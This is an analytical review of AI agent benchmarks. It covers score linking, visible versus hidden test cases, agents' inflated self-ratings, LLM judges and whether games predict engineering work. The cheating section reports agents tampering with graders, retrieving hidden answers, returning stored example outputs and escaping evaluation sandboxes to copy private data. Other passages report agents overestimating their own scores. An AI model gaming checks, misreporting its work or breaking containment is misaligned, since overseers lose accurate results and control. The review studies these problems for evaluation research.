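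Statistical methods can also link separate benchmarks if enough models have been tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, uses a large collection of scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch uses this method for its Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values fix the scale's position and the size of a point.

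*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar scale by fitting a set of anchor benchmarks first, so that recent benchmarks with few results can't distort the link between periods. These methods give each model a single overall ability score, so they may mislead when models improve much faster at some kinds of work than at others.

### Retiring one environment out of three

Suppose a benchmark averages scores from a compiler task, a database task and an aircraft task. The evaluator then retires the aircraft task because agents have learned to cheat its simulator. Three reference agents and a specialist in aircraft design have already taken all three tasks, but a new model takes only the remaining two.

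| Agent | Compiler | Database | Aircraft | Average of three | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 34 | 40 | 10 | 28 | 37 |
| Reference 2 | 45 | 55 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Reference 3 | 60 | 66 | 30 | 52 | 63 |
| Specialist | 30 | 36 | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| New model | 68 | 74 | – | – | 71 |

The reference agents' averages rise by 9, 10 and 11 points, although none of the agents changed. Dropping a hard task therefore accounts for about 10 of the 19 points between the old record of 52 and the new model's 71. Subtracting 10 puts the new model at 61 on the old scale, a gain of 9. Comparing it with Reference 3 on the two remaining tasks gives a gain of 8.

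The correction assumes that the new model has the same relative weakness at aircraft design as the reference agents. A score of 61 on the old scale implies 41 on the aircraft task. If the model would have scored 80 there, its old average would have been 74, so the corrected score is 13 points too low. The error is larger for the specialist, whose average fell from 42 to 33. Subtracting 10 from 33 gives 23, which is 19 points below its actual old average. Reference agents with varied strengths would reveal this risk, because their averages would shift by very different amounts.

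If the evaluator has published separate scores for each task, anyone can recalculate the old averages without the aircraft task and compare all the models directly. Reference agents are more useful when a new environment replaces the old one or the harness changes, because the evaluator then needs to rerun only those agents instead of every old model.

Losing one environment matters less when a benchmark has more of them. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated Game Arena's ratings ten times, leaving out a different game each time. The same four models stayed on top each time, and the reported correlations imply that between 10 and 26 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. The ranking of the leaders is fairly safe if one game is removed, but none of the tests removed more than one game at a time.

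### What to publish when an environment is retired

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report retiring a benchmark should contain. The report should identify the affected version, specify whether all or part of the benchmark is being retired, and give the reasons and timetable. It should also name any replacement, explain how to interpret past results, and let researchers keep using the old material. The paper recommends including a version number wherever the benchmark's name appears and planning from the start to archive its data and code.

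To keep scores comparable, an evaluator should also publish:

- every model's score in each environment, along with the averages before and after the change;
- the reference agents' results on both versions, with the same harness and on the same machine, and how much their shifts vary;
- the stored baselines, reference solutions and competing programs, with the date on which each was frozen;
- for a competition, the full match records, including who played whom and who moved first, and a list of the models that fix the scale.

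Other researchers can use these records to recalculate the ratings with a different method or set of environments. If the evaluator retires an environment because its scoring was faulty, they should also report which past results are affected, since linking two versions carries errors in the old scores into the new scale.

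## Whether a score without an answer key can be trusted

Comparable scores are useful only if the verifier measures the work the task asks for. Open-ended scoring makes this harder by giving agents more reason to exploit flaws in the measurement. An agent that has passed a pass/fail task gains nothing more by cheating, but an agent whose score keeps rising with the measured result can still gain, however good its work already is. Capping the score removes this incentive only for agents that reach the cap, and on most open-ended tasks few do.

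Answer keys don't prevent cheating either. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models look for ways to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work. The models weren't shown the verifiers' code, but they found a way to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22%. Some tasks had several flaws, so fixing one could leave others open.

Removing the answer key makes verification harder, because the verifier must correctly score designs that nobody has thought of yet instead of checking for one known behavior. It can also give too much credit when the agent has done nothing dishonest. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore separates reward hacking from passes that a weak verifier grants by mistake. In one of its examples, an agent worked backward from a partial hint to an answer that had no other justification.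 In another, an agent put its required tests in the wrong file, and the verifier did not detect the mistake.

### Visible and hidden cases

An honest agent can also earn too high a score by fitting its work to the cases it can see, if the verifier grades those cases. OWE-Bench, Mercor's set of 26 engineering tasks, grades hidden cases instead. To measure how much difference this makes, Cole and colleagues also scored each finished submission on the visible cases, using the same formula. They call the visible score minus the hidden score the deployment gap.

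On 21 tasks, the 14 models scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, with a 95% interval from 16.0 to 19.3. The comparison excludes five other tasks. In four of them, the submission is itself a forecast for the hidden cases, so it has no score on the visible ones. In the fifth, the extra grading would have cost too much.

That average combines tasks with quite different relations between the visible and hidden cases:

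| Visible cases | Tasks | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn the same way as the hidden ones | 9 | 10.6 points | Chess puzzles: 0.1 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points | Rebuilding parts from drawings: 19.3 |
| Different from the hidden ones by design | 8 | 23.8 points | Detecting faults in unfamiliar machines: 66.9 |

A gap between scores on the examples and on the hidden cases can have causes other than overfitting (tailoring work too closely to the examples). Two tasks deliberately test whether a model trained on some machines or regions works on others. They account for more than a third of the average gap, which is 12.3 points without them. Hidden cases can also be harder. On the concrete-building task, the agents' gap was about 11 points larger than the gap for the best-known designs, but about half of that difference came from building size, which counts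 for more in the hidden set.

A large gap is harder to excuse when the visible and hidden cases come from the same kind of data. In one such task, which asks for a shorter script that reproduces a series of database changes, the average gap was 54 points. Across the eight software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the visible cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

Grading the visible cases would raise every model's score but mostly preserve the ranking. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon, whose 35-point gap is about twice the other models' median. It would rise from eighth place to fifth. The direction of this change is more certain than its size. When Cole and colleagues resampled the tasks, Argon rose in 98.5% of the samples, but by three or more places in only 65%.

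Most of the rise comes from three tasks in computer-aided design (CAD). In drawing-to-CAD, the agent writes a program that turns drawings without dimensions into editable 3D models of machined parts. The agent receives example drawings along with the correct parts. Argon's best program scored a perfect 1.00 on two of the example parts. On a similar hidden flange, it made the outline too large and cut back the top edge, and scored 0.14. On a hidden bracket, it put a short, straight block where a leaning upright should have been, and scored zero. Argon ranked first on the visible parts in this task and seventh on the hidden ones. Without the three CAD tasks, grading the visible cases would lift Argon only from eighth place to seventh.

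Visible scores are still useful for choosing between attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest visible score out of eight, its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than a random attempt's. Picking by hidden score would have gained about twice as much. The method works worst on the tasks with the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores. In the machine-fault task, every submission had a perfect visible score, so the visible cases could not distinguish good submissions from bad ones.

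### Why further checks did not close the gap

Too little testing does not seem to explain the agents' overfitting, since most already test a lot. Six models submitted 96 programs for drawing-to-CAD and a related task based on 3D scans, and 88 of those programs compare the part they have built with the input and use the result to improve it. This includes 14 of Argon's 16 programs, even though Argon has the largest gaps.

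Cole and colleagues disabled the comparison in 16 programs written by GPT-6.1 Sol. Hidden scores fell by 26 points, so the comparison had helped on new parts. But visible scores fell by 47 points, so it had helped more on the examples.

In a separate experiment, the researchers took 192 finished submissions for two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory. They gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each submission, once with a neutral instruction and once with a validation instruction. The latter told the agent to compare every change with the existing version on the visible cases and to keep the original if nothing proved better.

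The agents became more cautious, resubmitting the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. Their hidden scores were no better, with a difference of −0.1 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that made a submission worse, the visible score held steady or rose, so the check did not detect the decline.

The likely explanation is that the visible cases didn't include the conditions that caused the failures. On the MicroPython task, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up individual practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, and measured its progress on those same programs. On a data-storage task, Claude Opus 5.5 never tested an unusually large first batch at full size. Repeating the existing tests would not have exposed either problem. But the experiment covers only two tasks and doesn't show whether agents would do better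 if they had to invent harsher cases.

### How agents rate their own work

Agents also fail to predict the gap between their visible and hidden scores. After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the model the task's instructions and the log of its own work, and asked it to forecast both scores. All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time, but contained it only 55% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the hidden score fell below the range.

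The models mainly erred in predicting how well their work would transfer. On 14 tasks, their average forecasts of the visible scores were within five points of the true figures, but they expected a gap of 7 points between visible and hidden scores, and the actual gap was 20. In half the runs, the models mentioned a risk that their work would not generalize, but their forecasts in those runs were just as far off.

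A forecast made afterward from a log may differ from what the agent believed while working. But in 89% of runs, the agent had estimated its own score along the way, and those estimates were 25 points too high on average.

Older agents made a similar mistake in chess. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, studied 34 chess programs that Claude Code and Codex wrote in 17 programming languages. The agents set up their own matches and estimated their programs' Elo ratings, usually without being asked. The researchers then measured the programs' strength against five opponents with known ratings. Of the 23 programs with both ratings, the agents overrated 15 by 200 to 1,100 points and underrated only three. The worst case was an assembly program with a claimed rating of 2481 and a measured rating of 1403.

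Part of the error came from the opponents. Agents usually tested their programs against Stockfish, a very strong chess program with settings that limit it to a chosen rating. On the researchers' computers, the 2400 setting played at about 2050, so an agent whose program won half its games against that setting would rate the program about 350 points too high. Agents also allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, which favors programs with a simple, shallow search.

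The agents typically played 10 to 30 games against each opponent, and 20 games between equally strong players leave a standard error of nearly 80 points. But chance alone would produce about as many low ratings as high ones, and the same errors would not recur in a rerun. When Acher and Jézéquel reran the agents' own tests for 11 programs, nine results were within 150 points of the original claim, and the new results averaged 348 points above the external ratings.

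Better testing methods helped agents rate their programs more accurately. One agent tested a chess program written in Rocq, a language for writing mathematical proofs, by playing 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels, and claimed a rating of 1500. The external matches put the rating at 1499, although a second analysis that included games between the agents' programs put it at 1315.

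These errors can affect the agents' work as well as their reported results. The chess agents used their ratings to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop, so a faulty test could lead them to keep useless changes or stop too early. An independent verifier can correct the final score, but only after the agent has made those decisions.

### Cheating and the protection of the verifier

Cole and colleagues also looked for deliberate cheating in all 2,912 leaderboard runs. They counted an attempt when an agent's commands showed that it was trying to raise its score without doing the engineering, for example by altering the grading or trying to recover hidden answers. Language models read every run, and the researchers checked each counted attempt by hand. They found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%, and seven of its eleven attempts were on one task.

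No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight attempts to cheat in other ways earned some reward, mostly by returning stored copies of public example parts instead of reading the drawing. The researchers set those eight scores to zero, which lowered model averages by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings.

The 1.3% is best read as a minimum, because checking the findings by hand removes false alarms but doesn't recover cheating attempts that the language models missed. It also can't be compared directly with the 22% of terminal tasks that models managed to cheat on, because those models were told to cheat. The 22% measures how vulnerable the tasks were, while the OWE-Bench audit measures how often agents tried to cheat without being asked.

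Several safeguards help explain why tampering failed. OWE-Bench's separate, offline verifier accepts only the files the task requires. It uses its own clean copies of the checking code and holds the hidden cases, so changing the agent's copies doesn't affect the grade. Mercor also tested each task beforehand on agents told to cheat.

The choice of baseline can also protect a score. In the task with the copied example parts, the baseline is the score that such a copy earns, so three of the six copies that received any reward scored zero on the final scale even before the researchers removed them.

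Other benchmark builders take similar precautions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, treats every submission as potentially hostile. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it with permissions that prevent it from changing the score or reading the expected results. The builders also attacked their own verifiers during development. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, nearly half of the tasks come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions, and the grader must classify each one correctly before the task is released. This tests whether the grader accepts valid but unfamiliar solutions as well as whether it rejects bad ones.

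All these safeguards depend on the surrounding computer systems being secure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environments, read the evaluation's published code and copied private evaluation data.

Where cheating is more common, the result can depend on how the evaluator counts it. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. According to a July 2026 article in eWEEK, a technology news site, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A benchmark therefore needs a published rule for scoring cheating as well as a way to detect it.

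A continuous measurement can make some cheating easier to detect. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the quantities that the tests normally discard. Two passing runs by GPT-5.3-Codex stood out in the measured quantity and turned out to be reward hacking. A pass/fail record would not have distinguished them from legitimate passes.

Two cases are too few to show that extreme scores reliably indicate cheating. An extreme score can also come from excellent work, like Claude Opus 5's large speedup on the portfolio task in the same experiment, and an agent could cheat just enough to get an ordinary-looking score. An extreme score is a good reason to read the code, but Dong and colleagues still rely on a strict acceptance check to keep invalid work from earning credit.

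Some cheating doesn't affect the measured result. When Acher and Jézéquel asked Codex for a chess program in CSS, a language for styling web pages, its early drafts used an existing Python library for the rules and moves, and used CSS only to draw the board. Such a program can play legal chess, and playing games against it could not test whether the chess logic was written in CSS. The researchers caught the problem by examining the code.

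### Programs or language models as judges

That example shows the main argument for judges that can read the work. A verifier that runs code can score only what its builder has made measurable. It can time a program or calculate the cost of a building, but it can't easily measure how maintainable the code is or how clear a written explanation is. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no acceptance check or measured objective for work that people usually grade with a rubric, such as a professional report.

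Creative work raises the same problem. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) grades with ordinary code where it can, but uses language models for work such as rendered scenes and music sessions. A benchmark that excluded everything code can't score would have more repeatable results but cover less of the work people want from agents.

The usual objection to language models as judges is that they are less accurate than coded checks at telling whether software works. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project on agents that operate desktop software, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The coded verifier agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and the language model on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, 97.3% against 92.2%, but errors accumulate across a task's items. If a task had three items with independent errors, the coded verifier would get the whole checklist right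 92% of the time and the language model 78%.

Some of this difference arises because the coded verifier inspected the final state of the software, while the language model worked from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. In *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for data engineering, two judge models also read the agent's output without seeing it run. The benchmark's own grading scripts ran the output on a live database and gave exactly the same scores each time. *DataClawEval* treats the scripts' scores as the truth, so it can show that the judges disagreed with the scripts but not that the scripts were right, which makes the human verdicts in *OpenComputer* better evidence.

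Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that advanced models show promise but still make many errors on detailed criteria for coding and research. Taking a majority vote of several judgments consistently helped, though each additional vote helped less.

A judge's errors matter more if agents can learn to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another language model scoring their answers. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, its scores rose sharply, while those from a panel of stronger judges rose much less and then leveled off. When the judge was the larger GPT-OSS-120B, its scores and the panel's rose together. A weak judge can thus reward a model for learning the judge's mistakes, though the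 extent varies by judge. A benchmark that grades one final submission gives an agent less chance to learn such mistakes, unless developers have already trained the agent against a similar judge.

Cole and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both keep language models out of the scoring, which removes the risk that a submission will persuade its judge. A fixed program can still score incorrectly, and agents can exploit its flaws repeatedly. But if it always gives the same submission the same score, other researchers can reproduce an error and confirm that a fix worked. This is a strong reason to use such a program wherever the goal can be measured.

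Some methods combine the two. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that gather evidence and run checks before reaching a verdict, which addresses the problem of judging software without seeing it run. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This could avoid rejecting good code for using an unexpected function name, but the tests may be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the tests language models wrote to repair faulty tasks failed on the correct solution. Benchmark builders can catch many such mistakes by first running the tests on a solution known to be correct.

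*Agents' Last Exam* limits each judge to narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, such as an image, and ordinary code combines the answers into a score. A person can check the individual answers, which is easier than working out why a judge gave a whole project 72 points.

Even OWE-Bench depends on language models outside its regular scoring. They read the 2,912 runs and flagged possible cheating, which changed eight scores after the researchers confirmed the findings. Language models suit this role well because they can read far more code than people can, and a mistaken flag doesn't affect a score unless a person accepts it.

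## Whether these benchmarks predict useful engineering work

A benchmark can score every submission correctly, separate the leading models for years, and still measure something few people need. Games run this risk because they can reward narrow strategy. A program wins at Core War by disabling rival programs in shared memory, which is of little use in payroll software. Skill doesn't carry over reliably even between games. In CodeClash, GPT-5 mini came second in the poker arena and last in Core War.

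Open-ended engineering tasks look more like real work, but their builders pick tasks that current models do badly on. Cole and colleagues accept that their OWE-Bench scores therefore describe the chosen tasks rather than engineering in general. They add that experts invented the tasks' settings, and that performing well in a simulation is no substitute for doing so in reality.

The case for games is that they resemble software development more than isolated coding problems do. Peng and colleagues point out that over 70% of functions in real code bases depend on other code, while HumanEval consists of 164 short, separate problems. Programmers also spend most of their time debugging and refining code. A competition gives a model a goal, feedback and rivals. The model's program has to run fast enough and handle situations that nobody listed in advance. In performance tuning and algorithm contests,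 a program's value depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

That argument covers only part of engineering work. Peng and colleagues complain that existing tests don't measure efficiency, robustness, maintainability or creativity. Games test the first two directly but not maintainability, as the cluttered code of CodeClash's winner showed. The paper also cites studies of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the best predictor of productivity gains was how often programmers accepted its suggestions, not how often the suggestions were correct. These findings are a good argument against relying on pass/fail tests, but a program's win rate doesn't measure whether programmers would accept the code either.

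### Rankings that disagree

Nine models appear in both OWE-Bench and Game Arena, where models play ten games against each other. The table compares their ranks in the results from Cole and colleagues and from Plomecka and colleagues.

| Model | OWE-Bench (of 14) | Game Arena overall (of 39) | Chess (of 39) | Dots and Boxes (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
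| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 21 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 9 | 23 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 Elo points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in chess, which corresponds to winning about 87% of their games. On OWE-Bench, Carbon is 22 points behind.

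Across the nine models, OWE-Bench and the overall Game Arena ranking have a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Most of the disagreement comes from the two Gemini models, and without them the correlation is 0.75. Among the eight games that all nine models play, the correlation with OWE-Bench ranges from −0.07 for Coin Game, a game of teamwork, to 0.80 for Dots and Boxes. Nine models are too few to estimate the overall correlation precisely, since a measured value of 0.13 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7.

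The comparison also can't show which ranking is the better guide to engineering, because the two benchmarks differ in several ways at once. Game Arena tests direct play, one position at a time, while an OWE-Bench agent has hours to test and revise its work. The models also differ in effort, with Carbon using about seven times as many tokens per chess move as Fable 5.2. But more thinking doesn't guarantee a better result, since Carbon also used the most tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes and finished last.

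### Correlations with coding benchmarks

A more direct test compares many models' scores in games with their scores on established benchmarks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) did this for video games that models play directly. Scores in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and scores in Candy Crush correlated notably with coding scores. Scores in Ace Attorney, a courtroom story game, correlated instead with scores on a language test.

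These results suggest that some games require abilities that coding also requires. However, stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so most pairs of tests will correlate across a set of models that ranges from weak to strong. Such a correlation is weak evidence of which of two leading models is the better engineer. Comparing several games with several benchmarks also makes it likely that a few pairs will correlate by chance.

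Models can rank differently on different coding tests too. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models on tasks in six programming languages and compared their scores across task categories. The rank correlation between scores for using programming interfaces and for understanding what code is meant to do was only 0.16, compared with 0.74 between understanding code's purpose and matching patterns. A weak correlation between a game and a coding benchmark is therefore not enough to show that the game is irrelevant, because scores for two useful coding skills can be just as weakly correlated.

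These correlations give little basis for predicting how much a model would help a software team from its rating on a game benchmark such as CodeClash, which rates programs that models write to play games. None of the correlations involves such programs or developers' productivity.

### What a set of games covers

Plomecka and colleagues try to identify the skills their ten games require by having 15 AI researchers rate each game from 0 to 5 on six kinds of demand. The raters study or enjoy games, and none is an author of the paper. They skipped games they didn't know. The table gives the average ratings for five games.

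| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Hidden information | Social reasoning | Language | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 15 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 | 9 |

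The ratings help in choosing games because they show which skills few games test. For example, only Word Association requires much language, so removing it would leave language almost untested.

The researchers also use the ratings to build a skill profile for each model. For each game, they subtract 50% from the model's average predicted win rate and multiply the result by the game's rating for each demand. They then average these products over the model's games. For example, a model with predicted win rates of 60% in chess and 40% in poker would have a planning score of (0.1 × 4.93 − 0.1 × 2.93)/2 = 0.10 over those two games, and a hidden-information score of (0.1 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 4.93)/2 = −0.22. Finally, they rescale each skill so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a model's profile depends on which other models are in the pool.

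A model's profile can describe its strengths broadly and still be wrong about a particular game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in Game Arena's first release, but Opus 5 scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. It won 54 of their 68 matches in four board games. But Sol won all eight of their chess matches, even though the raters considered chess the most demanding game for planning. Carbon's profile is near the top on every skill, and chess has similar ratings to Dots and Boxes on all six demands, yet Carbon came first in one game and last in the other.

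Part of the difficulty is that games rated as demanding more planning also tend to be rated as demanding more tactics. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.92 across the ten games, so the results can hardly distinguish a good planner from a good tactician. The raters also agreed less on the less familiar games, including Dark Hex, which only four of them rated.

More fundamentally, the raters judged what a game seems to require, not how a model wins it. A model could do well in a planning game by remembering common positions. None of the six demands concerns writing, testing or maintaining software, so the profiles can't show that the games cover what engineers do. To find out, researchers would need to rate engineering tasks on the same scale and check whether the models' profiles predict their results on those tasks.

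### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Rejecting the tasks that current models do well on, as OWE-Bench's builders did, lowers scores by construction and can also change the ranking.

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, including 40 that both solve. If the benchmark's builder rejects every task that A solves, 40 tasks remain. A now scores 0% and B scores 50% (20 of 40), although they tied on the full set. If the builder also rejects the tasks that B solves, both score 0%, but any third model still has an advantage over them.

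The effect also occurs in practice. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models, removing questions that simple classifiers could answer using the model's internal representation of the text. On one test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would have given about 33%.

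The models' ranking also depended on which one did the filtering. Some of that was probably noise, because the remaining scores were close together. But filtering also lowered the filtering model's own score more than the others' scores. Human annotators had disagreed about the answers to a disproportionate number of the surviving questions. Coding benchmarks may have a similar problem, since OpenAI found flaws in more than half of the SWE-bench tasks that its o3 model had trouble with.

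Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models. OWE-Bench's builders did this, which spreads the disadvantage across the group but doesn't remove it, so Claude Fable 5.2 may still have gained from not being in the group. Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't in it either, which should have helped it if anything, so the filtering is unlikely to explain its sixth place.

### Judging real freelance projects

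*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects, rather than games or simulators, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

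This result makes it less likely that filtering explains all of Fable 5.2's lead on OWE-Bench. The index is older than all three models, so its builders can't have chosen projects because these models failed them, and Fable 5.2 still leads by a wide margin.

The index results for the other two models are also closer to OWE-Bench's than to Game Arena's. Opus 5.5 and Astra are level on the index and within three points of each other on OWE-Bench. In Game Arena, Astra is 87 Elo points ahead overall and 460 points ahead in chess, where it should beat Opus 5.5 in about 93% of their games. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results are some evidence that long engineering tasks predict performance on paid work better than direct play does.

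The index is a limited measure of engineering because it covers remote freelance work in general. Someone also has to judge the results, so its scores are less repeatable than a simulator's. Its pass mark is set at the professional's level, so it could eventually saturate as the pass/fail coding benchmarks did.

### Learning on the job

Engineers also get better at a job as they do it, which a single attempt at a task can't measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether agents improve with practice at a little-known board game played almost entirely with cards. An agent plays the opening section ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs.

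Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues for using a game because figuring out something unfamiliar is much the same activity in a game as in a new job. In the first results, from July, scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played. The models kept losing cards to avoidable attacks and tried few different decks. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

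Newer models learn from practice, which Epoch AI measures as a model's score with ten playthroughs minus its score with two. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra playthroughs in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. GPT-6 Astra's average score was above the median human player's, but the comparison group was only 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own contacts.

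The results depend partly on how the harness handles memory. When a model's context fills up, the harness replaces it with a summary, and changing the timing raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, praised the game but concluded that the memory setup held models back. Epoch AI fixed a bug the audit found but refused to make agents reorganize their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill. That choice is reasonable for predicting how a model will work with ordinary tools, but it makes the score a poor measure of the most a model could learn.

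Astra's high scores also led Epoch AI to ban one card from the game in September. The model had worked out how to use the card to avoid much of the difficulty of traveling and conserving cards. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI considers the tactic legitimate, but it wanted the score to reflect more than finding one trick. In a real project, an engineer who found such a shortcut would usually get credit for it. The ban probably makes the benchmark a better test of learning, but a worse imitation of work in which only the result matters.
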